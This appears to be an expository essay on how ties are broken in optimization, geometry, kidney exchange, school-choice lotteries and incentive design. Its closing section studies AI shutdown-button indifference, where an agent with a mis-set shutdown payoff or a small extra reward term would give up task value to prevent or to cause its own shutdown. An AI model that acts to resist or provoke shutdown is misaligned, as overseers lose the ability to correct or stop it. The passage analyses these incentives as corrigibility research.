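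They leave ε unspecified and get the same result by lexicographic optimization, minimizing the total cost first and then the use of each link in numerical order. A similar sequence handles the dual. This approach avoids tiny numbers, but in the worst case it multiplies the number of linear programs by roughly the number of links.

### Three points on a line

Ties are harder to handle in geometry programs because they come in many forms. To test whether a point is inside a polygon, a program can draw a horizontal ray from the point and count the edges it crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. Edelsbrunner and Mücke show that a ray and an edge can meet in two ordinary ways, crossing or missing, and in four degenerate ways, such as when the ray runs along the edge. The programmer has to treat all four consistently, and some plausible treatments give wrong answers.

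Simulation of Simplicity removes these special cases by shifting every coordinate by a different power of ε. In the plane, for instance, the horizontal and vertical shifts can be as follows.

| Point number | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε^(1/2) | ε^(1/4) |
| 1 | ε² | ε |
| 2 | ε⁸ | ε⁴ |

For small ε, point 0 moves much further than the others, and mostly upwards. The exponents double from one shift to the next so that the shifts can't cancel. Simpler choices, such as different multiples of ε, can leave some ties unbroken.

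Many geometry algorithms rely on testing whether the path from A to B to C turns left or right. With A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (2, 0), the path is straight. The program then treats the lowest-numbered point as slightly higher than the other two. If that point is A, the path slopes down and then levels out, and if it is C, the path runs level and then rises. Both are left turns. If it is B, the path goes up and then down, which is a right turn.

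Changing the numbers therefore changes the answer, even though the points don't move. Suppose the three points lie along the bottom of a larger set, and the program has to find the corners of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around the set. B is a corner if the turn is to the left, and inside the hull if the turn is to the right. If the numbers come from the order in which someone entered the data, that arbitrary order determines whether B counts as a corner.

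With Simulation of Simplicity, the answers are at least consistent with each other, because they all describe the same slightly shifted set of points. The shift never changes the result of a test that wasn't tied. A program that reported a left turn for any three points on a line would contradict itself, because taking the points in reverse order must turn a left into a right.

This consistency requires exact arithmetic, since the program must test whether a quantity is exactly zero. Edelsbrunner and Mücke's prototype ran about ten times as fast with ordinary integers as with the long integers that exactness requires, but ordinary integers limited it to a narrow range of coordinates. Programmers have nevertheless kept using the technique. *Implementing Simulation of Simplicity for geometric degeneracies* (2022) describes programs that use it to intersect three-dimensional meshes and to find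 the volume of many overlapping cubes.

### Whether the perturbed answer is the right one

Burnikel, Mehlhorn and Schirra (1994), in *On Degeneracy in Geometric Computations*, argue that handling degenerate inputs directly is simpler and faster. Such inputs are common in practice. For example, if you pick 100 pixels on a standard screen, three of them will very likely lie on a line.

Part of their case is that shifting the input can make a program slower. If many line segments cross at a single point, shifting them can split that point into a separate crossing for every pair, so a thousand segments could produce almost half a million crossings. In another of their examples, many extra points lie along one side of a triangle. Shifting these points can turn each of them into a corner of the hull, so the program has to construct a shape with many sides instead of three.

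They also object that the program solves a slightly different problem, and that getting back to the original one can be difficult. If one segment ends exactly on another, a shift may pull them apart, and the crossing disappears from the output. Edelsbrunner and Mücke had already acknowledged this difficulty. They recommend cleaning up the output afterwards, for example by merging hull edges that lie on the same line, but concede that finding all the points on a hull's boundary is hard with any perturbation, because the program may discard a boundary point as an interior one.

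Handling degenerate cases directly took less code than people often assume. In the program that Burnikel and colleagues cite for intersecting segments, about 100 of 581 lines deal with degenerate cases, as do 134 of 1,124 lines in their hull program. The programs cover only two problems, and experts in the field wrote both, so the figures are weak evidence of how well an ordinary programmer would manage with a more complicated problem.

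In a 1998 paper on what a perturbed answer means, Raimund Seidel defined a perturbation as a curve that starts at the actual input. To compute with it, one takes a limit as the shifted input moves back along the curve. For a quantity that changes continuously, such as the area of the hull, every curve gives the same limit, which is the correct answer. A list of corners changes abruptly, so different curves can give different lists, and the choice of curve matters when someone acts on the list.

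Rejecting perturbation doesn't remove the arbitrary choice, either. Burnikel and colleagues observe that their hull algorithm can be seen as choosing a perturbation as it goes, moving each new point very slightly towards the hull built so far. The order in which the points arrive then determines how ties are broken, as the numbering does in Simulation of Simplicity.

### The solver as a hidden tie-breaker

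In the two-machine problem, the simplex method gives all ten hours to one machine even if nobody has written a tie-breaking rule, because it stops at a corner. Interior-point methods, which Karmarkar introduced in 1984, tend towards the middle of the optimal set instead. According to Spielman and Teng, some versions compete with the simplex method and are occasionally better.

Many of them do so because they add a term of their own. To stay away from the boundary, they maximize

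x + y + λ[log x + log y + log(10 − x − y)]

and gradually reduce λ towards zero. Each logarithm falls without limit as the solution approaches the corresponding boundary. At λ = 1 the best point is about (4.59, 4.59), and at λ = 0.001 it is about (4.9995, 4.9995). As λ goes to zero, the total approaches its maximum of 10 and the split approaches (5, 5). The logarithms no longer affect the total, but they have determined how to divide it.

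That middle depends on how the modeler wrote the constraints. If the model lists x ≥ 0 twice, log x appears twice in the formula, and the solution moves towards (6.67, 3.33) even though the allowed region is the same. Solvers often remove obvious duplicates before they start, but they may miss less obvious ones. Im and Wolkowicz mention that researchers have deliberately added redundant constraints to make an interior-point method travel close to the boundary.

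Switching solvers can therefore move five hours of work from one machine to the other with no change to the model. Changing a solver's settings can do the same. Many interior-point solvers finish with a procedure called crossover, which moves the solution to a corner, so turning it on or off can change the schedule.

### When the shift must have a size

Infinitely small shifts work in the simplex method and in geometry because the program only has to determine which of two quantities is larger. When decisions depend on random events, the shift may need an actual size, and a shift with an actual size has a drawback.

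*Degeneracy is OK* (Jiang, Ma and Zhang, 2022) studies network revenue management, the problem an airline faces when it sells seats. T customers arrive one at a time. Each wants a certain itinerary and will pay a certain price, and the airline must accept or reject the request immediately. An online policy is a rule for making these decisions without knowing future requests. Its regret is the average revenue it loses compared with a planner who knows all the requests in advance.

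Many policies repeatedly solve an optimization problem that uses average demand in place of unknown future requests. For continuously varying prices, earlier researchers had proved that the regret of such policies grows only with the logarithm of T, but they had to assume that the problem wasn't degenerate. In particular, any resource not expected to run out had to have spare capacity proportional to T. Jiang and colleagues point out that in practice spare capacity tends to grow only with the square root of T.

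A standard remedy for degeneracy is to shift each capacity by δT, where δ is a small positive number. This changes the achievable revenue by an amount of order δT. The earlier policies also have regret of order 1/δ relative to the shifted problem, because a smaller shift leaves the problem closer to degenerate. Ignoring constants, the total is

δT + 1/δ

which is smallest when δ = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. An infinitely small δ would make the second term infinite. For a million customers, the best δ is 0.001 and the total is 2,000, whereas the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. The calculation covers a particular family of earlier policies, so it does not prove that every policy with a perturbation has regret of order √T.

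Jiang and colleagues do better without perturbation. Their policy's regret grows no faster than the square of log T if the list of itineraries is fixed and no price within each itinerary's range is too unlikely. The constant in this bound grows exponentially with the number of itineraries, so for a large network the bound guarantees an improvement only when T is very large.

They prove that the regret grows only with log T under two further conditions: prices don't cluster too heavily at any point, and the dual problem satisfies a curvature condition. This second result is a new proof for one of the earlier policies, which is unchanged. The policy could already handle degeneracy under those conditions, but the old proof had needed an assumption that excluded it.

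## Who gets what when an allocation rule is indifferent

Allocation rules often don't favor one person over another. When an organization assigns kidneys or school places, several allocations may be equally good by its main objective but benefit different sets of people. Whatever breaks the tie then determines who gets a kidney or a school place.

### Kidney exchange

Many patients who need a kidney have a willing donor who is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange looks for patients who can swap donors. In the simplest swap, two patients each receive a kidney from the other's donor. Longer cycles are possible, but exchanges usually limit them to three or four pairs because all the operations have to happen at the same time. Otherwise, a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney.

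The main objective in kidney exchange is usually to maximize the number of transplants, which often leaves ties. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three patient-donor pairs. One patient has blood type A and a type B donor, and the other two patients each have blood type B and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so two patients get a kidney and one goes without. If there is no rule for ties, the details of the solver determine which of the two type B patients gets the kidney.

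Freedman and colleagues wanted to base this choice on people's moral judgments. They asked 100 people, recruited online, which attributes a kidney policy should consider, and kept the three most popular, which were age, health-related behavior and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients, two at a time, and chose which one should get a kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Participants chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0 percent of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of skin cancer in 6.4 percent.

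The researchers converted these answers into weights with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each profile i a score pᵢ such that the chance of a participant choosing i over j is pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). They set the highest score at 1, which made the lowest about 0.003.

Their algorithm uses the two-stage method, so the weights can never reduce the number of transplants. It fixes the number of recipients at its maximum, Q, and then picks the solution with the highest total weight. They restricted the weights this way for a moral reason, which was that the participants had only chosen between one patient and another, so their answers didn't show whether they would save one favored patient rather than two others.

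Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, with and without the weights. Pairs joined and left the pool each day, and each planned transplant went ahead with a probability of one half, because many real matches fall through at the last minute. Both versions matched about 61.7 percent of pairs, although the weights could have changed the total, since each day's matches affect who is left in the pool the next day. Without weights, the algorithm matched about 62 percent of pairs for every patient profile, but with them it matched pairs with the top-ranked profile nearly twice as often as pairs with the lowest-ranked one.

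The weights mainly affected the pairs that were hardest to match, those with a type O patient or a type AB donor. Type O patients can only take type O kidneys, and type AB donors can only give to type AB patients. Among these pairs, patients with high weights did substantially better than before and patients with low weights did substantially worse. All other pairs had roughly the same high chance of a match with or without weights. A tie-break only affects patients who are in some of the tied solutions but not others, and easily matched patients are in nearly all of them.

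### Squeezing the weights

The top profile's weight is more than four times the next one's. This shows that survey participants very consistently preferred that patient, but not that saving the patient is four times as important. Freedman and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with weights that kept the same order but decreased in equal steps from 1 to 0.993.

| Patient profile | Weight from the survey | Squeezed weight |
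|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

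The outcomes barely changed, and other weights that kept the order also made little difference. In these simulations, the order of the weights was almost all that mattered.

Squeezing the weights together didn't make them weaker, because the scale of a term that only breaks ties doesn't matter. Every solution in the second stage has exactly Q patients, so subtracting 0.993 from each weight lowers every total by the same amount. After rescaling, the squeezed weights are equivalent to 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, so the test changed only their relative spacing.

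The spacing between weights can matter in principle. Suppose two solutions differ only in that one includes patients with the first and last profiles in the table, and the other includes patients with the second and third. The first solution scores higher under the survey weights, 1.003 to 0.339, but the second scores higher under the squeezed weights, 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases were evidently too rare to affect the results much. Most ties were probably between one patient and another, where only the order of the weights matters. A committee would probably be wasting its time debating whether a weight should be 0.2 or 0.3, but moving a profile up or down the ranking could change who gets a kidney.

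Freedman and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and don't recommend using its weights in a real exchange. They say that doctors, patients and other stakeholders would need to help set the weights.

### Deferred acceptance

School districts face a similar problem when families can choose among schools and the popular ones have too few seats. Many districts now use deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each student submits a ranked list of schools, and each school has a priority order for students.

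1. Every student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
2. Every rejected student applies to the next school on their list. Each school compares its new applicants with those it has provisionally accepted, keeps the ones with the highest priority and rejects the others.
3. The second step repeats until no rejected student has a school left to try. The provisional places then become final.

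The resulting assignment is stable, which means that no student would rather attend a school that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. The procedure is also strategy-proof, meaning that no student can do better by submitting a false ranking. A student can safely rank a very popular school first, because if it rejects them, they can still displace someone at their second choice.

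Deferred acceptance needs a strict order of applicants at every school, but real priorities are usually coarse. In Boston, for example, *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) reports that priorities depend on whether a student already attends the school, has a sibling there or lives within walking distance. Many students therefore have the same priority, and districts break these ties by lottery. Some districts give each student one lottery number for all schools, and others give each student a separate number at each school.

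### A tie-break that helps nobody

Breaking ties by lottery can make some students worse off without making anyone better off. *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2009) shows this with three students and three schools that have one seat each. The students are called Ana, Ben and Cal here, and the schools North, South and West.

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
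|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | South | North | West |
| Ben | North | South | West |
| Cal | North | South | West |

South's priority order is Ben, Ana, Cal, and West's is Cal, Ana, Ben. North has no priorities, so it uses a lottery, which puts Ana first, Cal second and Ben third.

Ana applies to South, and Ben and Cal apply to North. North keeps Cal, who has the better number, and rejects Ben. Ben applies to South, where he has priority over Ana, so South rejects her. Ana applies to North, which rejects Cal because her number is better. Cal applies to South, is rejected, and ends up at West. The final assignment is Ana at North, Ben at South and Cal at West.

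Ana and Ben would both like to swap, since each has the other's first choice. The swap would leave Cal at West and violate no one's priority. Cal prefers North to West, but North gives him no priority over Ben. Only Cal's lottery number prevents the better assignment. It beat Ben's at North and set off the chain of rejections without benefiting Cal.

North's lottery has six possible orders. Three of them give Ana and Ben their first choices straight away. Two put Cal first, so he gets North, Ben gets South and Ana gets West. Only the order Ana, Cal, Ben produces the avoidable loss, so the probability of that loss is one in six.

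*What's the Matter with Tie-breaking?* (Erdil and Ergin, 2008) introduced a way to repair such losses, called stable improvement cycles. For each school, the procedure lists the students who prefer it to their assigned school and keeps only those with the highest priority, including any who are tied. It then looks for a loop in which each student is on the list for the next student's school. In the example, Ana is on the list for South and Ben is on the list for North, so they trade places. Erdil and Ergin proved that such a loop exists whenever another stable assignment would make some students better off and none worse off. Repeating the trades until no loops are left therefore removes all the loss that can be removed without violating priorities.

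### One lottery or one for each school

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues helped New York City redesign its high school admissions for the 2003–04 school year, when more than 90,000 students were applying. City officials thought giving each student a separate lottery number for every program would be fairer. The economists' examples and early simulations supported using one number per student, but the officials agreed to this only after seeing simulations based on students' actual applications.

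The economists later ran a similar comparison for 78,728 eighth graders who applied in 2006–07. The table shows averages over 250 random draws. The last column shows the results of applying stable improvement cycles to the single lottery's assignments.

| Outcome | One lottery | A lottery for each program | One lottery, then improvement cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 32,105 | 29,850 | 32,702 |
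| Second choice | 14,296 | 14,562 | 14,383 |
| Third choice | 9,279 | 9,860 | 9,209 |
| Fourth to twelfth choice | 17,434 | 19,030 | 16,822 |
| No place | 5,613 | 5,427 | 5,613 |

About 2,255 more students got their first choice with a single lottery than with separate lotteries, but about 187 more were left without a place. More students got one of their top seven choices with a single lottery, while more got one of their top eight with separate lotteries, so neither rule was better at every point on the list.

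Separate lotteries lead to fewer first choices because they can give two students good numbers at the wrong schools, leaving each with a seat the other would prefer. If schools have no priorities, this can't happen with a single lottery. The student with the best number gets their first choice, the next gets the best school still available, and so on, so nobody would want to swap with a student who has a worse number. Priorities complicate this, as Ana and Ben's case shows, but Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that if separate lotteries produce an assignment that no single lottery could have produced, a different assignment would make some students better off and none worse off, without violating any priorities.

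A single lottery leaves slightly more students without a place than separate draws at each school, because a bad number counts against a student everywhere. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) describes a separate draw as an "independent second chance" and models groups of applicants whose rankings at different colleges are correlated to different degrees. If one group's rankings become more correlated, more applicants in every group get their first choice, but members of that group become more likely to end up without any place, and everyone else becomes less likely to. The proof assumes that admission cutoffs fall as correlation rises, which the paper proves for two colleges and, under symmetry conditions, for more.

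An applicant therefore does best with a separate lottery number at each school when everyone else has one number for all schools. A district that used both methods would favor the applicants with separate numbers, even if each school's own lottery treated the two groups equally.

### The limit on repairing the loss

On average, stable improvement cycles would have given 1,488 of the New York students, or 1.9 percent, a school they preferred, without making anyone worse off. Every one of the 250 single-lottery draws left some students who could have gained this way. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues ran the same test on about 2,900 elementary school applicants in Boston and found that only 6.5 on average would have gained. They suspect the number is so low mainly because families' preferences follow a different pattern there, owing to the city's geography and the younger age of the children.

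The trades give students a reason to lie. Suppose Ana's true order is South, West, North, and nothing else about the example changes. Ben still displaces her at South, but she now goes to West, her second choice, while Ben stays at South and Cal at North. Nobody can do better without making someone else worse off, so there are no trades to make in the improvement cycles. If Ana instead claims to prefer North to West, she is first assigned to North, her true last choice, and then trades that seat for Ben's at South, her true first choice.

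Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that, for any tie-breaking rule, no strategy-proof mechanism can improve on deferred acceptance with that rule. A mechanism counts as an improvement if it sometimes makes a student better off and never makes any student worse off.

To prove this, suppose that a strategy-proof mechanism improved on deferred acceptance and gave some student a better school, S. If the student listed only S, deferred acceptance would leave them without a place, because otherwise they could have gained from a false ranking, which deferred acceptance makes impossible. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues show that any assignment that improves on the one made by deferred acceptance places exactly the same students. The other mechanism must therefore also leave this student without a place. But then a student who truly wanted only S could get it by submitting the original, longer list,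 so the mechanism isn't strategy-proof.

The theorem allows strategy-proof mechanisms that avoid waste altogether, such as letting students choose schools one at a time in lottery order, ignoring the schools' priorities. But any such mechanism must sometimes leave a student worse off than deferred acceptance would.

Whether the loss in New York is worth repairing is a matter of judgment. Che and colleagues consider the potential gain modest relative to the loss of strategy-proofness. Erdil and Ergin argue that students would gain little from misrepresenting their preferences, since a false ranking that secures one school may forfeit the chance of a better one. But the estimate of 1,488 students assumes that the submitted rankings are truthful. Although families had little reason to misstate their preferences under deferred acceptance, they might have ranked schools differently if they had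 expected trades, so the real gain could be smaller.

### Lottery luck in New York and Chile

*Rules, Choice, and Chance* (Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a student's lottery number matters. New York still gives each student a single number, while Chile draws a separate one for every application. The researchers divided each system's 2024–25 high school applicants into ten equal groups by lottery luck.

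In New York, about 16 percent of students were left without a place, but the share was 1.5 percent among the luckiest tenth and 44.1 percent among the unluckiest tenth. The luckiest tenth were also more likely to get their first choice (71.8 percent, compared with 13.3 percent) and one of their top five (97.3 percent, compared with 45.7 percent).

These figures come from simulated applications, because New York publishes only aggregate data. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues generated preference lists that roughly reproduced the published results for the city's 32 districts. In the average district, the simulated share of students who got one of their top three choices was off by 5.55 percentage points. When they tested the method on Chile, using only the kind of data available for New York, it underestimated the overall share of students who got a place by about 11 points. The exact New York percentages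 are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size couldn't explain a gap of more than 40 points.

For Chile, the researchers had the real preference lists of 124,492 applicants. The share who got their first choice fell by only 16 percentage points from the luckiest tenth to the unluckiest, compared with 58.5 in New York. But it is less clear who counts as lucky when students have several lottery numbers. The researchers used each student's best number among their top five choices. When they instead used the number at the student's first choice, the decline in Chile was almost as steep as it would have been with a single lottery, since that number largely determines whether the student gets into that school. New York and Chile also differ in many other ways, including how many schools students list and how many seats are available.

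A cleaner comparison applies both rules to the same Chilean applications. With one lottery, 56.1 percent of applicants would get their first choice, compared with 53.9 percent under the current rule. The share left without a place would be 12.0 percent instead of 11.7 percent. As in New York, a single lottery gives more students their top choices, while separate lotteries do slightly better further down the list. A single lottery would also widen the gap between lucky and unlucky students in their chances of getting a top-five choice or any place. That result holds for every measure of luck the researchers tried except one that depends on the assignment itself.

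Despite the wider gap, almost the same number of students are left without a place under both rules, and before the draw, a student's overall chance of missing out is nearly the same too. The main difference is that under a single lottery, one number predicts much of the outcome. This matters because New York tells families their lottery numbers before they apply. Knowing the number doesn't change the best order in which to list schools, but a student with a bad number has reason to list more of them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that when the city first released the numbers in 2021, it gave families little explanation, which probably helped the more privileged ones.

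They also tested whether New York could help unlucky students by requiring everyone to list at least 15 programs. About 4,450 more students would get a place, but about 4,300 fewer would get one of their top three choices. Among the unluckiest tenth of students, the share with a top-three choice would fall from 32.9 percent to 19.4 percent. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes families would fill the extra lines with programs they actually want.

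### When a lottery is fair

The case for a lottery is strongest when nothing relevant distinguishes the applicants. If two children live equally close to a school and neither has a sibling there, neither has a better claim to the last seat. The seat cannot be divided, but a lottery can give each child an equal chance of getting it. It also gives families no reason to compete over things that should not matter, such as who applied first.

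An arbitrary rule without randomness offers no such guarantee. In the kidney simulations without weights, every patient profile did equally well, so the solver's tie-breaks didn't favor the young or the healthy, but they may still have been unfair to individuals. A solver that always broke ties in favor of the pair listed first could pass over the same patient day after day. Chile is replacing its random draws with numbers computed from each student's ID and the program's code. This can work as well as a lottery if applicants can't choose their IDs and officials can't adjust the formula to get the results they want. Anyone with the data can also check the result.

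People may disagree about whether applicants really are tied. Most participants in the kidney survey thought that a 30-year-old had a stronger claim than a 70-year-old, so to them a lottery between the two would have ignored a relevant difference. Someone who thinks age is irrelevant will find weighting by age unfair, even if it never reduces the number of transplants. The two-stage method protects that number but can't settle whether age should count.

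Lotteries also don't account for how strongly people prefer one option to another. In an example from Che and colleagues, three students all prefer school A to B and B to C, but not equally strongly. Each school has one seat and no priorities.

| School | Value to student 1 | Value to student 2 | Value to student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under deferred acceptance with a lottery, each student has a one-in-three chance of each school, for an expected value of 5/3. If student 3 took B for certain and the other two drew lots for A and C, each student's expected value would be 2. All three would prefer this arrangement before the draw, but no one could tell this from their rankings alone, because the rankings are identical.

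A variant called choice-augmented deferred acceptance uses the tie-break to obtain the missing information. Each student submits a ranking and names one target school, which favors them over tied applicants who named a different one. In the example, students 1 and 2 name A and student 3 names B, which produces the better arrangement. Real priorities still come first, and students still do best to rank schools truthfully. But they have to choose their target strategically, since the best choice depends on what the others do.

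## Designs that depend on what an indifferent agent does

A designer writes a contract to influence an agent's behavior. If the contract leaves the agent indifferent between actions, the agent breaks the tie, whereas a lottery breaks ties for the people it affects. The contract may then work only if the agent chooses the action the designer wants.

Suppose an employer (the principal, in economics) wants a worker to make an effort that costs the worker 1 and earns the principal 10. The principal pays a wage for the effort and nothing otherwise. At a wage of exactly 1, the worker ends up with 0 whether or not they work. If the worker works when indifferent, the principal makes 9, the highest possible profit. If the worker doesn't, the principal makes nothing.

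The tie comes from optimizing the contract, not from the particular numbers in this example. If the worker strictly preferred to work, the principal could cut the wage slightly without changing the worker's behavior. The principal therefore gains by cutting the wage until the worker is indifferent. The same happens in many incentive schemes, because designers don't want to give up more than they must.

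Favorable tie-breaking means an indifferent agent does what the designer wants, and adverse tie-breaking means it doesn't. Under adverse tie-breaking, no wage is optimal. The principal makes 8.99 at a wage of 1.01 and 8.999 at 1.001. Profit keeps rising as the wage falls toward 1, but at exactly 1 the agent is indifferent and profit drops to zero.

| Wage | Profit, favorable tie-breaking | Profit, adverse tie-breaking | Profit if the worker has a hidden cost of 0.02 |
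|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 8.99 | 8.99 | 0 |
| 1.03 | 8.97 | 8.97 | 8.97 |

The principal can fix this by paying 1.01, which secures the effort for an extra 0.01, provided the principal knows the worker's costs to within 0.01. If the job also involves a hidden cost of 0.02, such as a slightly longer commute, a worker paid 1.01 is 0.01 worse off than if they had stayed at home. So unlike a tie-breaking coefficient, which has to be small compared with the gaps in the main objective, a premium has to be large compared with whatever the designer has left out.

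It's usually better to pay too much than too little. Suppose the hidden cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1. A premium of p secures the effort with probability 10p, for an expected profit of 10p(9 − p). The expected profit rises until p reaches 0.1, so the principal should pay the full 1.10 and make 8.90.

### Making the tie-breaking rule part of the solution

Adverse tie-breaking can also leave a game without a stable outcome. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs one shop $2 and the other $1. Customers will pay up to $5 and buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if prices are equal. The low-cost shop wants to charge just under $2, but there is no highest price below $2, so no pair of fixed prices is stable. If all customers went to the low-cost shop at equal prices, both shops could charge $2 and neither would gain by changing its price.

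Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, proposed treating the rule that settles such cases, called a sharing rule, as part of the solution instead of part of the game's description. A solution then consists of a sharing rule and a strategy for each player, possibly random, such that no player gains by switching strategies. They proved that every compact game has such a solution. Roughly, a game is compact if each player's options form a closed and bounded set.

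The theorem guarantees that a suitable rule exists, but not that anyone follows it. In the wage example, the rule that makes an optimal contract possible is that the worker works at a wage of 1. The worker has no reason either to follow this rule or to break it.

### Committing first and letting the other side respond

The wage contract is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. The solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor and a weak one if the follower breaks them against the leader. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) applies these concepts to a defender who divides guards among targets and an attacker who has studied the pattern. It describes ties in these games as "a fundamentally recurring situation".

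Ties recur because the defender keeps moving guards towards the most attractive target until another is equally attractive. Suppose one guard covers a museum and a bank. The attacker gains 10 from an unguarded museum and 5 from an unguarded bank, while the defender would lose 3 at the museum and 9 at the bank. If the guard spends two thirds of the time at the museum, the attacker expects to gain 3.33 at either target, but the defender expects to lose 1 if the attacker chooses the museum and 6 if the attacker chooses the bank.

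A small adjustment fixes this. If the guard spends 66 percent of the time at the museum, the attacker expects 3.4 there and 3.3 at the bank, so the attacker chooses the museum. The defender's expected loss is then 1.02. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) describes a general result by von Stengel and Zamir. In generic games, even if all ties go against the leader, the leader can get arbitrarily close to the payoff it would get if ties went in its favor. Generic games are dense, meaning that any game has generic ones arbitrarily close to it.

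The games people design in practice may be among the exceptions. Suppose a single patrol must cover two targets at once, and the targets are worth the same to the attacker but not to the defender. Every patrol schedule then leaves the attacker indifferent, so the defender cannot adjust the schedule to steer the attacker toward the less valuable target. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* notes that researchers have often assumed the defender can induce the favorable response, even in games with scheduling constraints, despite little systematic work on when this is true.

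When the leader can make the follower prefer the desired response by a small margin, doing so reduces the leader's payoff only slightly. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) reports simulations in which the follower's payoffs ranged from −1 to 1 and the leader had to make the desired response better than the alternatives by a set margin. Compared with favorable tie-breaking, the leader lost nothing measurable with a margin of up to 0.001, 2 or 3 percent with a margin of 0.01, and 21 to 39 percent with a margin of 0.1. In one setting, 9 of 100 games had no solution with the largest margin. The leader can therefore protect against ties and very small hidden terms with little loss, but not against errors as large as 5 percent of the payoff range.

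### Prices that clear the market only on paper

Market-clearing prices create ties for many people at once. If two buyers value a painting at 10 and 8, the lowest price that clears the market is 8. At that price the second buyer is indifferent between buying the painting and keeping the money. Supply equals demand only if this buyer doesn't buy.

With more buyers, the excess demand can be much larger. Suppose each of 100 buyers values two items at 1 and wants only one of them. One is a shared item that every buyer values, and the other is an item that nobody else wants. A price of zero clears the market, because each buyer can take the unshared item. But the buyers know only their own values, so they can't tell which item is shared. If the items have random labels, about 50 buyers will ask for the shared item, whatever rule they use to choose.

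*Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (2015) proves that this can happen in general. Unless buyers can coordinate after seeing the market, excess demand for a single good can grow in proportion to the number of buyers, whatever tie-breaking rules they follow. The paper also gives a condition on the buyers' valuations that excludes such cases and limits the excess to one buyer per good at the lowest market-clearing prices, so a seller with one spare copy of each good could serve everyone. The limit isn't zero because, as with the painting, the lowest price is one at which another buyer is indifferent about buying.

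### Utility indifference and the off switch

Some researchers have proposed making an AI system indifferent on purpose. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A system whose goals give it a reason to survive also has a reason to take control of the explosives or the person. Making it indifferent to the explosion would remove that reason.

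Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this idea into a model with a shutdown button. They want an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands, and it should otherwise pursue its task. In the model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The argument for indifference has three premises:

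1. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
2. Its utility comes from the task if nobody presses the button and from shutting down if somebody does.
3. Shutting down after a press is worth exactly as much as the most it could get from the task without one.

So making a press more or less likely doesn't change what the agent can expect to get, and it won't give up anything to do either. Soares and colleagues prove that the third premise matters. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will sacrifice some performance on its task to prevent a press, and if the reward is too high, it will do the same to cause one, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose.

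Suppose the task is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50 percent. The agent can lower the chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent, but either action reduces the task's value to 9.

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the chance at 50% | Lower it to 10% | Raise it to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, and only because interfering would lower its utility. If it could disable the button without that loss, both choices would be worth 10, and the three premises would not favor either. A forum comment titled *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* points out that the tie-breaking rule then determines whether the system gets itself destroyed.

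A tiny auxiliary term also ends the indifference. Suppose the designers subtract 0.001 from the agent's reward for each step so that it finishes quickly, but leave the reward for shutting down at 10. With one step left, continuing is worth 9.999. The agent will now take any action that makes a press more likely if the action doesn't reduce its reward, and would give up as much as 0.0004 in reward to raise the chance of a press from 50 to 90 percent. If the designers added 0.001 per step instead, the agent would try to prevent the press. When many steps remain, these amounts add up, and the agent will give up more reward to influence whether the press happens.

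The designers could include the cost when they calculate the payoff for shutting down. But they would have to do the same for every small term in the agent's objective, including any it picked up in training without their knowledge. Such a term would have the same effect as the worker's hidden cost of 0.02, but here the designers can't add a premium to be safe, because that would give the agent a reason to seek shutdown.

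### What indifference leaves out

Even exact indifference isn't enough to achieve all three goals that Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists for a system with a switch: the system should want to keep the switch working, shouldn't want to prevent a press, and shouldn't want to cause one. Indifference is aimed at the last two. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that an indifferent agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

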